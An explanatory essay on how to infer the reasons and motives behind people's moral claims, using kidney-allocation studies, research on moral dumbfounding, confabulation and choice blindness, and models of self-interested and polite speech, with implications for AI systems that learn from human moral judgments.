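# Inferring the reasons and motives behind people's moral claims

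## What can lie behind a moral claim

A moral claim is a statement that something is right, wrong, fair, owed or blameworthy. Such a claim is often little more than a verdict, and what led the speaker to that verdict is a separate question. Philosophers of action and moral psychologists have long studied this question. It has also become a practical problem in artificial intelligence, where researchers train models on people's moral judgments and hope the models will judge new cases as those people would.

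Suppose someone says that heavy drinkers should go behind other patients on the kidney transplant list. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* reports that surveys consistently find that the lay public wants a patient's "own fault" to count. In a study of public opinion, described in a Texas A&M press release carried by Neuroscience News, alcohol use disorder consistently ranked last for deservingness. People could rank patients this way for at least five quite different reasons or motives.

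Five people might say that drinkers should get lower priority for a kidney transplant, each for a different reason. One believes that drinkers die sooner after a transplant, so the kidney gives them fewer extra years of life. Another thinks that people who damaged their own health have a weaker claim than people who had bad luck, whatever the survival figures. A third finds drunkenness disgusting. A fourth wants to seem responsible to the people in the room, and a fifth is repeating what their friends say. Because their reasons differ, they can come to disagree when something changes, such as the survival figures or their friends' opinions.

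| What produces the sentence | New figures: drinkers survive just as long | The speaker answers alone and anonymously | The patient drinks, but an inherited disease destroyed the kidneys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief about survival | Drops the claim | Same claim | Keeps it, if drinking still shortens survival |
| View about desert | Keeps it | Same claim | Softens or drops it |
| Disgust | Keeps it | Same claim, perhaps in harsher words | Keeps it |
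| Wish to look responsible | Keeps it until the audience has heard the figures too | May drop it | Says what the audience would approve of |
| Repetition of friends | Keeps it until the friends change their line | Same claim, with little conviction | Has no ready answer |

Real people probably mix the reasons and motives that the table lists separately, but experiments have distinguished some of them. Ubel, Jepson and colleagues (2001), in *Allocation of transplantable organs*, asked prospective jurors to divide 100 organs between two groups of 100 patients. One group had a history of drinking or smoking and a worse prognosis because of it, and the jurors gave it 33% of the organs. They gave it fewer in versions where the habit had also caused the organ failure, which fits a view about what patients deserve but isn't explained by beliefs about survival alone. Whether the habit was alcohol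 or cigarettes made no significant difference.

An earlier experiment got a different result on blame. In *Social Acceptability, Personal Responsibility, and Prognosis in Public Judgments and Transplant Allocation* (1999), 283 prospective jurors in Philadelphia were asked to distribute hearts among transplant candidates, including smokers, people who ate fatty food against their doctors' advice and people who injected drugs. Prognosis influenced the jurors' allocations, but whether a patient's behaviour had caused the heart failure did not. The jurors also gave fewer hearts to the drug users than to the other two groups, even when the drug users had the better outcomes. Neither prognosis nor blame explains that difference, and the paper concludes that many people simply consider such patients less worthy.

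The two experiments covered different behaviours and worded their cases differently, so it is hard to say which result on blame would hold for kidneys and alcohol. Both also report group results, and the same mean can come from different individual choices. A mean of 33 organs could result from every juror giving 33, or from a third of the jurors giving none and the rest splitting the organs evenly.

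### Why the verdict alone misleads a learner

An AI system learns from human judgments by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the choices people made in a set of example cases, and it then applies those numbers to new cases. What it learns is often a utility function, a rule that gives each option a score so that the person prefers the option with the higher score. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, describe the linear version that many earlier studies used: multiply each feature of a patient by a weight, add up the results, and give the kidney to the patient with the higher total. With two features it looks like this:

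score = *a* × (years of life gained) + *b* × (1 for a heavy drinker, 0 for anyone else)

Suppose that in every training case, the drinker would gain 8 years from the kidney and the non-drinker would gain 12. A speaker who cares only about years gained (*a* = 1, *b* = 0) and one who cares only about what patients deserve (*a* = 0, *b* = −1) would both choose the non-drinker every time, so their records would be identical. If the drinker in a new case would gain 15 years and the non-drinker 12, the first speaker would choose the drinker and the second would choose the non-drinker. A model trained on those records must predict the same choice for both speakers, so it would be wrong about one of them.

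More varied training cases would clear up this confusion, but they would not help identify a speaker who wants to look responsible, because the formula includes only features of the patient and has no term for the speaker's audience.

The split between survival and desert also appeared when Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney. Some counted past drinking or smoking because they took it as a sign of how the patient would fare or would look after the organ. Others wanted patients to answer for what they had done. One of them said past behaviour "should absolutely matter" if the patient had been warned. A few disregarded the habit because it was in the past, or first wanted to know whether the patient had gone through treatment for addiction.

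### Reasons, causes and motives

A speaker who is asked why drinkers should wait might answer that their transplants fail sooner. That answer is the *stated reason*, the consideration a person gives when asked why they hold a moral claim. Most people would call it "the reason", but philosophers use more precise terms, and that precision is useful for this subject.

A *justifying reason* (philosophers mostly say "normative") is a fact that counts in favour of an act or a claim, whether or not anyone has it in mind. A *motivating reason* is the consideration on which the person actually based their judgement, whether or not they report it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a corrupt Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a justifying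 reason to introduce it, but that is not her motivating reason.

The same is possible in the transplant list example. Suppose drinkers' transplants do fail sooner, and the speaker knows this and says so. If the speaker would have made the same claim on hearing that the transplants last equally long, then something other than this good reason, such as disgust, produced the claim. The speaker need not be lying. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a person sees two reasons to hoover early in the morning (there will be no time later, and the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour) but acts on only one. That person could truthfully cite the other as a reason for hoovering early.

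Conversely, a consideration can move someone without justifying anything. Othello kills Desdemona because he thinks she has been unfaithful. She has not, so even on his own terms he has no justifying reason. Some philosophers would call her supposed infidelity his motivating reason and others only an "apparent reason", but they agree about what guided him. A speaker who relies on outdated survival figures is in the same position. Whether a patient's fault is a justifying reason is a harder question, and it belongs to ethics. In *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, which deals with livers, the case for counting past drinking depends on whether the patient knew the risk and could control the habit, and addiction puts that control in doubt. Opinion polls cannot settle the question because, as *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* points out, what ought to be does not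 follow from what people prefer.

A *cause* of a claim is anything that, if it changed while everything else stayed the same, would change whether the person makes the claim. The older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry applies this test to Othello, who would not have killed Desdemona if he had not believed she was unfaithful, even if he still cared about his reputation. Causes form a wider class than motivating reasons. Othello's jealousy helps to explain the murder, but the consideration he weighs is the infidelity, not his jealousy. Disgust at drunkenness can likewise cause the claim about the transplant list without the speaker ever counting it in the claim's favour.

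The test gives an awkward result when either of two thoughts would have been enough on its own. Suppose the speaker both blames drinkers and expects them to die sooner. Removing one of these thoughts changes nothing, so by the definition neither is a cause. An investigator has to vary both together to see that they matter.

A *motive* is an end that making the claim serves for the speaker, such as helping someone, gaining standing or harming a rival. Making a judgment is different from voicing it. Suppose the speaker's sister, who does not drink, is waiting for a kidney. The speaker has sincerely believed since before she fell ill that drinkers do worse after transplants, but only now says so, at every public meeting. Without the sister's illness, the speaker would still hold the belief but would not voice it. An honest speaker would also stay silent without the belief, so both the sincere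 belief and the motive, which is partly selfish and partly loving, cause the claim. Finding the motive therefore does not show that the speaker is insincere, and it has no bearing on whether drinkers survive less long after transplants.

### How the causes fit together

A moral claim can have five kinds of input. The first is values, such as the view that years of life matter or that people should answer for their choices. The others are factual beliefs, intuitive reactions such as disgust, social aims such as looking responsible or fitting in with friends, and noise, such as how tired the speaker is, how the question was worded, or which patient they heard about last. These inputs also affect one another. Disgust can make a grim survival figure easier to believe, and people pick up facts as well as slogans from the friends they want to fit in with.

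The reason a speaker gives for a moral claim is a second output, with its own causes. It draws on the beliefs and values that the speaker can put into words, and on social aims, since some reasons sound better than others. Disgust may influence the claim without showing up in the stated reason. The claim also influences the stated reason, as the speaker looks for a defence of what they have said. A defence that played no part in the judgment is a rationalisation, which psychologists have tried to detect in the laboratory. So a stated reason that fits the claim is only weak evidence of what caused the claim, because the two would often fit even if neither had produced the other.

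Oedingen, Bartling and colleagues (2020), in *Public preferences for the allocation of donor organs for transplantation*, describe what may be a real case of one reason standing in for another. They ran six discussion groups in Hannover with a total of 31 people, and did not specify an organ. Arguments about patients' own fault caused the most moral discomfort. Some participants avoided it by appealing to prognosis: one thought it justifiable to pass over alcoholics, smokers and drug users because they do worse after a transplant. Oedingen and colleagues interpret the appeal to prognosis as a substitute that let people avoid the dilemma, and they add that survival with and without such habits is now very similar.

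If Oedingen and colleagues are right, participants gave prognosis as their reason, but something closer to blame drove their judgments. However, the researchers do not report showing anyone the survival figures to see who would change their mind. The participants may have been misinformed, in which case their false belief about prognosis was a real cause of their judgments. Oedingen and colleagues also allow that some people may have said what they thought the group wanted to hear, which would make the stated reason partly a result of the group setting.

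Stated reasons still have some value as evidence, because people learn something about a speaker from which explanation the speaker chooses. Lewry, Tsai and Lombrozo (2024), in *Are ethical explanations explanatory?*, studied explanations of social change such as "women were given the right to vote because denying this right is morally wrong". In two studies, with 513 and 328 participants, people inferred from such an explanation that the speaker believed in moral progress and in moral principles. The inference had some basis, because in two other studies people who held those beliefs were more inclined to accept such explanations.

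By the same logic, a speaker who says "they did it to themselves" shows that they think fault can decide someone's place in a queue. This is worth knowing even if the speaker felt disgust before thinking of that reason.

### Predicting, explaining and finding what a person would endorse

An AI system that works with moral claims could predict what a person will say, explain why they say it, or find what they would endorse on reflection. A system that does one of these well may not do the others well.

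A model can predict people's moral verdicts just by producing the right output. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tests roughly this kind of prediction, for groups rather than individuals. The researchers gave language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text, a series of choices about which of two patients should get a kidney. They put each choice to a model many times and compared how often it picked Patient A with how often people did. A close match would show that the model reproduces the spread of human verdicts, but not whether it weighs anything that people weigh.

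Explaining a moral judgment means finding its causes, which makes it possible to say what would happen if one of them changed. Keswani and colleagues note that psychologists mostly build computational models of moral judgment to explain it, while AI researchers have mostly asked whether the model and the person reach the same verdict. A model that predicts verdicts without explaining them can keep working for a long time, as long as new cases resemble the old ones. In the example with 8 and 12 years, the predictions were all correct until the case of the drinker with 15 years. Some of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed cared about the difference between prediction and explanation for its own sake. One worried about AI in kidney allocation because "they don't have my thought process".

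The remaining task is to find out what the speaker would still claim after getting the facts right, noticing the disgust and thinking the matter through. Four of the 20 interviewees changed their minds about whether some feature of a patient mattered while reasoning about it in an hour's interview. One had said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant should not count, but when choosing between two patients began to treat those hours as a sign of the patient's quality of life. A model that had learned from the earlier answer would have predicted that answer accurately, but it is much less clear whether the later answer was closer to what this person values or was only a product of the conversation.

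When a speaker makes a moral claim because their friends make it, it is easy to explain the claim and to predict that the speaker will repeat it to the same people next week. But neither the explanation nor the prediction is enough to work out what the speaker would endorse if they thought about it, and it may be that nobody knows this yet, including the speaker.

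## Whether people know the reasons for their own moral judgments

The easiest way to find out why someone thinks heavy drinkers should wait longer for a kidney is to ask them. An AI system could do this at almost no cost and keep asking for as long as the person would answer. Many psychologists would distrust the answers. They argue that moral judgments come from fast intuitions, and that people come up with explanations afterwards to defend those judgments. If so, an explanation is poor evidence of what caused the judgment.

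Jonathan Haidt, an American psychologist, set out this view in 2001 and called it *social intuitionism*. He used "moral intuition" to mean a judgment that appears suddenly in consciousness, with a feeling of good or bad, and without any awareness of having weighed evidence. The review *Moral judgment as information processing* treats the claim about fast intuitions and the claim about later reasoning as separate, each needing its own evidence. Either can be true without the other. A chess player may see a good move at once and still explain correctly why it is good, and someone who has thought about transplants for a week may still publicly give a reason other than the one that persuaded them.

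The review also points out a weakness in the evidence for after-the-fact reasoning. Most of it comes from people's judgments about themselves, and people prefer to believe they are clever, healthy and well liked. Someone judging a stranger's place on a transplant list has less at stake, but their moral views can still bias their later reasoning, for instance about whether a procedure was fair.

### What people leave out

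Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the classic case against self-report in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In their best-known demonstration, shoppers compared pairs of stockings laid out in a row and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers favoured the one furthest to the right. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain a choice often have no access to the process behind it and rely on common beliefs about what influences such choices, as an onlooker could. On this account, a person's explanation can still be right if the common belief holds in that case.

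The stockings are an extreme case because they were identical, so there was no good reason to prefer one. A person who ranks transplant patients has real differences to consider and may well have considered them. The demonstration shows that people can be confidently wrong about what caused a choice, but not how often they are wrong about the reasons for their moral judgments.

Philosophers and psychologists call a sincere but ill-grounded and inaccurate explanation a *confabulation*. *Stranger than Fiction* discusses examples from consumer choice, moral judgment and hiring, and describes how the inaccurate explanation also leads the person to adopt other ill-grounded beliefs. A speaker who is disgusted by drunkenness but cites survival figures to explain their judgment may become more convinced that drinkers' transplants fail.

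Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser (2006) tested how well people could explain their moral judgments, one principle at a time. They gave people pairs of stories that differed in a single respect, and asked them to justify judging the two differently. The verdicts fitted three principles:

- Harm caused by an action is worse than the same harm caused by an omission.
- Harm intended as a means to a goal is worse than harm foreseen as a side effect.
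- Harm that involves physical contact with the victim is worse than harm without contact.

People generally cited the principles about action and contact to explain their judgments, but not the principle about means and side effects. The usual illustration of that principle is a runaway trolley about to kill five people. A bystander could divert it onto a track where it will kill one person, or could use one person's body to stop it. One person dies and five live in both cases, but the victim is a means of saving the others only in the second. Many people think the second is worse but cannot say why.

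On this evidence, whether asking people for their reasons works depends on the principle involved. Even a correct answer is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems, because the stories in a pair differ in only one respect. A participant could find that difference by comparing the stories, as an onlooker would, even if it had not guided their verdict.

### Verdicts that outlast their reasons

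Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy produced the most famous evidence for social intuitionism in 2000. They interviewed people about acts that seem wrong but harm nobody. Many kept condemning an act after running out of reasons, which the researchers called *moral dumbfounding*.

*The causal cognition of wrong doing* describes the study, in which undergraduates at the University of Virginia heard three stories. One was about stealing to save a loved one's life, which the researchers expected people to reason about calmly. Another was about incest between a brother and sister, and the third was about cannibalism. The researchers also invited the students to drink juice in which a sterilised cockroach had been dipped, and to sign away their souls after death. In the incest story, Julie and Mark sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer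 afterwards. When a student objected that they might have a disabled child or damage their relationship, the interviewer replied that the story ruled this out.

At the start, 20% of participants said that what Julie and Mark did was OK, and by the end 32% did. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, note that these figures suggest a dumbfounding rate of 68%. That rate counts everyone who still disapproved, including anyone who still had a reason. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Just wrong?* that the study had only 30 participants, never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, and was the only evidence for dumbfounding for almost two decades. Haidt and Björklund later described a second study, in which half of the participants did a distracting task during the interview. The task made dumbfounding more common but didn't change people's verdicts,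 which would be odd if the verdicts depended on the reasoning that the task disrupted.

Royzman and colleagues reply that most participants did have reasons, but the interviewer had disallowed them. People who hear that two siblings slept together and came to no harm may not believe it. In the researchers' studies, participants tended to doubt that the act was harmless, even after hearing the interviewer's counterarguments. The researchers could still get these participants to appear dumbfounded, though the participants later took it back. Royzman and colleagues attribute this to politeness, because a person who hears "no harm was done" takes it as a request to stop mentioning harm. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* gives a similar description of the interviews, in which participants stopped offering reasons once the experimenter had dismissed them all.

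Some participants also objected on grounds unrelated to harm, such as a rule against sex with relatives. The interviewer does not answer that objection by insisting that nobody was hurt. When Royzman and colleagues excluded people who endorsed a reason about harm or a social norm, the dumbfounding rate fell to about zero.

Royzman and colleagues' criteria may exclude too many people from being counted as dumbfounded. Participants readily endorsed the possible reasons they were offered, but people can agree with a listed reason without having based their judgment on it. McHugh and colleagues put the rate of wrongful exclusions at 50% under those criteria and below 10% under their own stricter ones. They still found some dumbfounding with the stricter criteria. In their 2023 studies, they counted only people who chose "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". Half of a sample of 42 Chinese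 students did so for at least one of four stories, as did 49% of 181 Indian participants. For the incest story alone, the rates were 17% and 18%.

Even these lower figures may be somewhat high. Participants who chose the alternative answer, that the act was wrong and they could provide a "valid" reason, then had to type the reason. Someone whose reason had just met three counterarguments might hesitate to call it valid, and by the second story participants knew that choosing this answer meant typing a reason. In the Indian sample, 26% were dumbfounded by the story of a man pushing someone in front of a trolley to save five people, more than by the incest story. The researchers had chosen the trolley story because they expected people to reason about it, so a missing reason does not point specifically to disgust.

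People can also be dumbfounded because of what they are asked to justify. Uhlmann and Zhu found that people who condemned a harmless but offensive act were less often at a loss when asked to justify their judgment of the person instead of the act. The jurors in the heart transplant experiment who seemed to regard drug users as less worthy might have had the same difficulty. If a speaker's real objection is to what drinking reveals about someone's character, they may give a weak answer about survival when asked why drinkers should wait.

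### How a reason becomes a habit

People can judge quickly based on a reason they once thought through. McHugh and colleagues argue that judging an act wrong is like sorting any object into a category, and that practice makes the sorting automatic. After a person has deliberately applied a rule many times, the verdict can come without effort. Someone who grew up hearing that people must answer for their choices may immediately put drinkers last, and would be right to name that rule as the reason.

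The same theory explains why people lack reasons for some verdicts. According to *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, people rarely discuss taboo acts. They call the act wrong, perhaps with an expression of disgust, and change the subject, so they learn the verdict without rehearsing an argument for it. But people do argue about who deserves what, so a speaker making a claim about organ allocation will usually have some argument ready.

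That argument may have started as a rationalisation. Suppose a speaker feels disgust at drunkenness, ranks drinkers last for a transplant, and then borrows a friend's remark that drinkers waste organs. At first the remark only defends a judgment the speaker has already made. But the speaker may repeat it for years and start asking of every patient whether the organ would be wasted. The remark then helps cause the speaker's later claims. Haidt's model allows for this, because he held that the reasons people give can change the intuitions of those who hear them. So showing that a reason came after one judgment doesn't show that it plays no part in later ones.

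### Defending the opposite view

While dumbfounded people have too few reasons for their judgments, people in experiments on *choice blindness* can give reasons for choices they never made. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes the original version, in which participants picked the more attractive of two faces and the researchers secretly handed them the other. When asked to explain their choice, participants could be led to give reasons for preferring the face they had rejected.

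In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people walking through a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. About half rated general principles, and the rest rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as government surveillance of e-mail. Some of the original statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When participants folded the page over the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back and uncovered new statements beside the old ratings. A person who had agreed that the state ought to forbid mass surveillance now appeared to have agreed that the state ought to permit it. The researchers then asked each participant to read out and explain three answers, including two they had reversed.

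Participants corrected 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues, counting people who said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. They accepted the other reversals, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. Three raters then read the transcripts without knowing the original answers. By their unanimous judgment, 53% of participants argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. People noticed reversals more often when they had given extreme ratings, but they still missed 31% of the reversals at the ends of the scale.

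These explanations fitted the altered ratings that participants saw in front of them, so they could not have been accurate reports of why participants gave their original ratings. The same people may still have correctly remembered their reasons for the answers nobody had altered. But a listener could not rely on fluency to tell accurate explanations from confabulated ones.

The result is also a problem for social intuitionism. Hall and colleagues observe that if a gut feeling had produced the original rating, the reversed statement should have felt wrong. People may still register a reversal that they don't report. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) tested political statements in Argentina and found that people were less confident about reversed answers even when they had not detected the reversal.

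### Planting a cause

Investigators can tell whether a person's explanation of a judgment is right only if they know what caused the judgment, and in the dumbfounding interviews nobody knew. In a stronger design, researchers introduce a possible cause themselves. They give it to some people at random and withhold it from others, check whether it changes the verdicts, and then see whether the explanations mention it. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else.

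For the transplant list, researchers could tell half of their respondents that most earlier respondents put drinkers last. Suppose 60 out of 100 people who hear this put drinkers last, against 40 out of 100 who don't. Then, leaving chance differences aside, at least 20 of the 60 did so because of what they heard. If only 5 of the 60 mention other people's opinions, at least 15 were moved by them without saying so. In general, if a share *p*₁ gives the verdict with the planted cause and a smaller share *p*₀ without it, and a share *m* of those who give the verdict with it mention it, then

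share moved without mentioning it ≥ (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁ − *m*

The formula gives a minimum for the group. It cannot identify which 15 people they were.

In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked participants whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a trolley that will otherwise kill five people. Before judging, each participant read an answer that ChatGPT had given in December 2022. The advice was for or against pushing, came with or without its argument, and was attributed to either ChatGPT or "a moral advisor". The researchers analysed the judgments of 1,269 people who correctly recalled the advice and who had given it. The table gives the percentage who said that pushing was right.

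| Source and form of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without argument | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without argument | 77% | 23% |

The direction of the advice made a difference of 43 to 59 percentage points. Including an argument made no significant difference, even though participants rated advice with an argument as more plausible. So a participant who attributed their judgment to the strength of the argument would probably have been mistaken. However, the question put to ChatGPT already mentioned sacrificing one person to save five, so people who got advice without an argument still knew the main reason for pushing.

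Krügel and colleagues asked people to rate how plausible the advice was and how much moral authority the advisor had, rather than collecting written explanations. Among people who followed the advice, those who thought it came from ChatGPT rated the source as less authoritative but the same advice as more plausible. Krügel and colleagues interpret this as rationalisation, in which people who had followed a source with little authority credited its argument instead. They reject the reverse explanation, that people followed ChatGPT because they found its advice plausible, since this would require random assignment to have failed. But the comparison covers only people who followed the advice, a group that random assignment did not create. Perhaps people need to find advice more plausible before they will take it from a chatbot.

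*Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, September 2026) reports an experiment that collected explanations. It gave 2,159 people two everyday dilemmas each, from a set of 135 posted on a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. Participants gave a verdict and a confidence rating. Some then saw how the forum's users had split ("controversy"), some saw how certain each side had sounded, and some saw both, but none were shown any arguments. A control group sorted the dilemma by topic instead. Everyone then judged again.

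Chen and colleagues counted a judgment as weakened if the person changed the verdict or lost confidence. This happened in 5.3% of control responses, 10.6% with certainty alone, 15.9% with controversy alone and 12.1% with both. The displays also made some other participants more confident. Participants could choose to explain why they had or hadn't changed, and 2,744 of the 4,318 responses included a usable explanation. A language model coded what each explanation mentioned. In a test sample, it agreed with an expert 95% of the time on whether an explanation mentioned the split.

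Of the explanations from people who had seen only the split, 32% mentioned it. Most of these people had not changed their judgment, so the other 68% did not necessarily miss a cause. It is fairer to look only at the responses that weakened. By the formula above, at least two thirds of them weakened because of the display. Of the 112 that included an explanation, about 54 (48%) mentioned the split. So close to a fifth or more came from people whom the split had influenced but who did not say so. The numbers are almost the same for responses that gained confidence. When people saw only certainty, at least half of the weakened responses were due to the display, and at most 31% of the explanations mentioned it. These are rough estimates from small groups, and they assume that people who left the optional box empty were otherwise similar.

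Chen and colleagues also report that people who saw the displays were more likely to change their judgment without explaining why. About 5% of all responses weakened without an explanation after people saw the split, compared with 2% in the control group. But more people changed their judgment in the groups with displays. Among the responses that weakened, a little over a third lacked an explanation in both the split and control groups.

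Half the explanations named the cause, which is far better than the result with the shoppers, none of whom named position. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because the researchers had trained participants to read the display, showed it moments before the second judgment, and asked straight afterwards what had changed. If the cause were a friend's remark from last year, people would probably name it less often.

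### When a stated reason is good evidence

A stated reason deserves more trust when it names something that the person had to notice and understand, and would not mind admitting. For someone choosing which patient to treat, a patient's stated chance of survival meets both conditions. The order in which the patients appeared does not, because it can affect the choice without the person noticing, and a wish to impress an audience is often something people would rather not admit. It also helps to ask people what ought to count before they see any patients, since they cannot yet be defending a choice between them. They may still misjudge how much each factor will sway them, which researchers have checked by comparing the weights people report with the weights inferred from their choices.

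Omissions from a person's explanation are much weaker evidence. Many people in Chen and colleagues' experiment were influenced by the forum's verdicts without mentioning them, so a speaker who never mentions friends may still be following their views. Explicit denials are a little more informative. Of the people who dismissed the forum's split as irrelevant, 96% kept both their verdict and their confidence, compared with 72% of everyone who saw the split and wrote an explanation. But they wrote their denials after answering again, so some may have been reporting that their answers hadn't changed.

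An interviewer who keeps pressing after a person has run out of reasons may also get one that played no part in the judgment, and "I don't know" is a more useful answer than that. If an AI assistant that keeps notes on a user's views records one the wrong way round and reads it back, the results of Hall and colleagues suggest that the user may well accept the mistake and argue for it. The assistant would then have a fluent explanation to support its error. When a language model explains its own answer, fluency is just as poor a guide to whether the explanation is accurate.

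The best way to test a stated reason is to see whether the person applies it to cases they have not yet discussed. A speaker who cites survival to put drinkers at the back of the queue should put other patients with poor prospects there too, and should change their mind if new figures show that drinkers survive as well as other patients. If the speaker does both, survival is now guiding the claims, even if it began as a cover for disgust.

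## The social and self-interested motives of moral claims

Someone may apply the survival argument to every patient on the transplant list and still voice it for a social reason, such as to comfort a friend or earn a listener's trust. An AI system that ignores such motives may record a remark as one of the speaker's lasting values, even though the speaker would have said something else to a different audience.

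### Lying, emphasis and convenient belief

The speaker in the earlier example, whose sister needs a kidney, tells every public meeting that drinkers do worse after transplants. The sister's illness could have led to this claim in at least three ways. The speaker may be lying and privately think drinkers do just as well. They may have believed the claim for years and be raising it now because it is useful, which is called *strategic emphasis*. Or they may be sincere but have come to believe the claim because it suits them, perhaps by reading only the studies that found worse outcomes for drinkers.

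These speakers would all sound the same at the meeting. A private bet on the survival figures would expose the liar, who would bet against their own public claim. It would not distinguish strategic emphasis from convenient belief, because in both cases the speaker believes what they say. To tell those two apart, an investigator needs to know what the speaker thought before the sister fell ill.

A bet can test whether people believe their own claims about survival, because somebody can look up the answer. No figures can settle whether past drinking *ought* to count, so a lie about one's values is harder to catch. The nearest substitute for a bet is probably a choice with something at stake, such as picking a rule for the transplant list before knowing which relative will need a kidney. Even then, people's guesses about which relative is likely to fall ill would affect their choice.

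### Principles that follow the money

Researchers rarely have a record of people's views from before they had a stake in a matter, but an experiment can create the stake. *Equity or equality?* (DeScioli, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2014) did this with a small typing job, described in Newswise's *People change their moral values to benefit themselves over others* (2014). The Typist transcribed three paragraphs, and the Checker transcribed one of the same three. If their versions matched, the pair earned a cash reward, and the Typist decided whether to split it equally or take 75% for having done more of the work.

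Most Typists took the larger share. Participants also rated how fair and moral each rule was. Typists favoured payment in proportion to work, while Checkers favoured equal payment. When the researchers collected ratings before and after assigning roles, people's views moved within minutes towards the rule that paid them more.

In the last experiment, both partners transcribed one paragraph, so the Typist could no longer claim to have done extra work. 78% of Typists split the money equally, and their moral judgments no longer shifted in their own favour.

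Strategic emphasis can't easily explain the shift, because participants rated the same rules both times rather than choosing which of their views to mention. The remaining explanations are lying and convenient belief, and the last experiment is consistent with both. A liar would drop a claim that nobody would accept, and people also need an argument to persuade themselves. DeScioli and colleagues call the behaviour "strategic advocacy", but we can't tell from their results how many of the advocates believed what they said.

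People arguing about who should get a transplant can appeal to many respectable principles, including survival, fault, need and time already spent waiting. A speaker with a stake in the outcome can usually find one that helps their case. But noticing that a claim suits the speaker reveals only a little about their motive, because they might have made the same claim anyway. Some Typists, for example, would have favoured payment by work whichever role they got.

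### Speech as a trade-off between goals

Speakers also care about how a listener will feel and what the listener will think of them. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, turned this into a formula. Their standard example isn't a moral one: Bob recites a poem and asks Ann, who knows about poetry, how good it was. Ann gives each remark *w* that she could make a total score:

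total(*w*) = *ω*₁ × information(*w*) + *ω*₂ × kindness(*w*) + *ω*₃ × image(*w*) − cost(*w*)

She is more likely to choose a remark with a higher score:

probability of saying *w* ∝ exp(*α* × total(*w*))

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the probabilities of all the available remarks add up to 1. The other terms are as follows.

- *Information* is the natural logarithm of the probability that Bob assigns to Ann's true opinion after hearing the remark. It is 0 if he becomes certain of her opinion, and it falls further below 0 the more the remark misleads him.
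- *Kindness* is the value to Bob of the rating he would infer from the remark, on average, whatever Ann really thinks.
- *Image* is the logarithm of the probability that Bob assigns to the mix of goals Ann wants him to see in her. The number *φ* describes that mix, from 0 (only kind) to 1 (only informative).
- *Cost* rises with the number of words.
- The weights *ω*₁, *ω*₂ and *ω*₃ add up to 1 and express how much Ann cares about each goal.
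- *α* sets how reliably she picks the best remark. At 0 she chooses at random.

The image term depends on the listener thinking about the speaker. Bob knows that people can be honest, kind or both, so he considers which opinions and goals would make Ann's remark likely. If she says the poem was terrible, he can conclude that she probably means it, because she wouldn't say that to be kind. If she says it was amazing, either the poem was good or Ann was being nice.

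If Ann wants to look honest, she can make a harsh remark, because Bob can't attribute it to kindness. In Yoon and colleagues' model, a speaker who wants to *appear* informative speaks more negatively than one who simply is. Someone making a moral claim might likewise condemn drinkers more harshly than they privately judge them because the audience admires plain speaking.

An investigator could infer a speaker's weights from their remarks. Suppose a patient who kept drinking against medical advice asks a friend how badly he behaved. The friend thinks the patient behaved badly and can say either "it was wrong" or "it wasn't terrible". The blunt remark would leave the patient 80% sure of the friend's real opinion, and the soft one would leave him 20% sure but score one point higher on kindness. This example ignores image and cost and sets *α* to 1. A friend with weights of 0.8 on information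 and 0.2 on kindness would choose the blunt remark 71% of the time. With the weights reversed, the friend would choose it 37% of the time.

The kinder friend is therefore about 2.2 times as likely to make one soft remark. Eight soft remarks in ten such conversations would be about 140 times as likely under the kinder weights. Researchers make the same comparison across the whole range of possible weights, favouring those that make the observed remarks probable.

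This inference works only because the example specifies the friend's real opinion. If the friend thought the drinking was a minor lapse, "it wasn't terrible" would be accurate, and we could infer little about the friend's kindness from it.

Yoon and colleagues avoided the problem by telling their 202 participants what Ann thought of the poem, on a scale from zero to three hearts. They also said whether Ann wanted to be informative, make Bob feel good, or both. Participants then chose what she would say by combining "It was" or "It wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". When the work was bad and Ann had both goals, they often chose indirect remarks such as "It wasn't terrible". The researchers had not mentioned Ann's image, but it had a large weight when they fitted their model to the choices.

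| Goal the researchers gave Ann | Information | Kindness | Image | Mix she projects (*φ*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be informative | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Be kind | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Both | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

The full formula accounted for 97% of the variation in people's choices, compared with 92% without the image term and 96% without the kindness term. On a stricter comparison, which penalises a model for being flexible enough to fit almost anything, the full formula did at least 50,000 times better than the next best.

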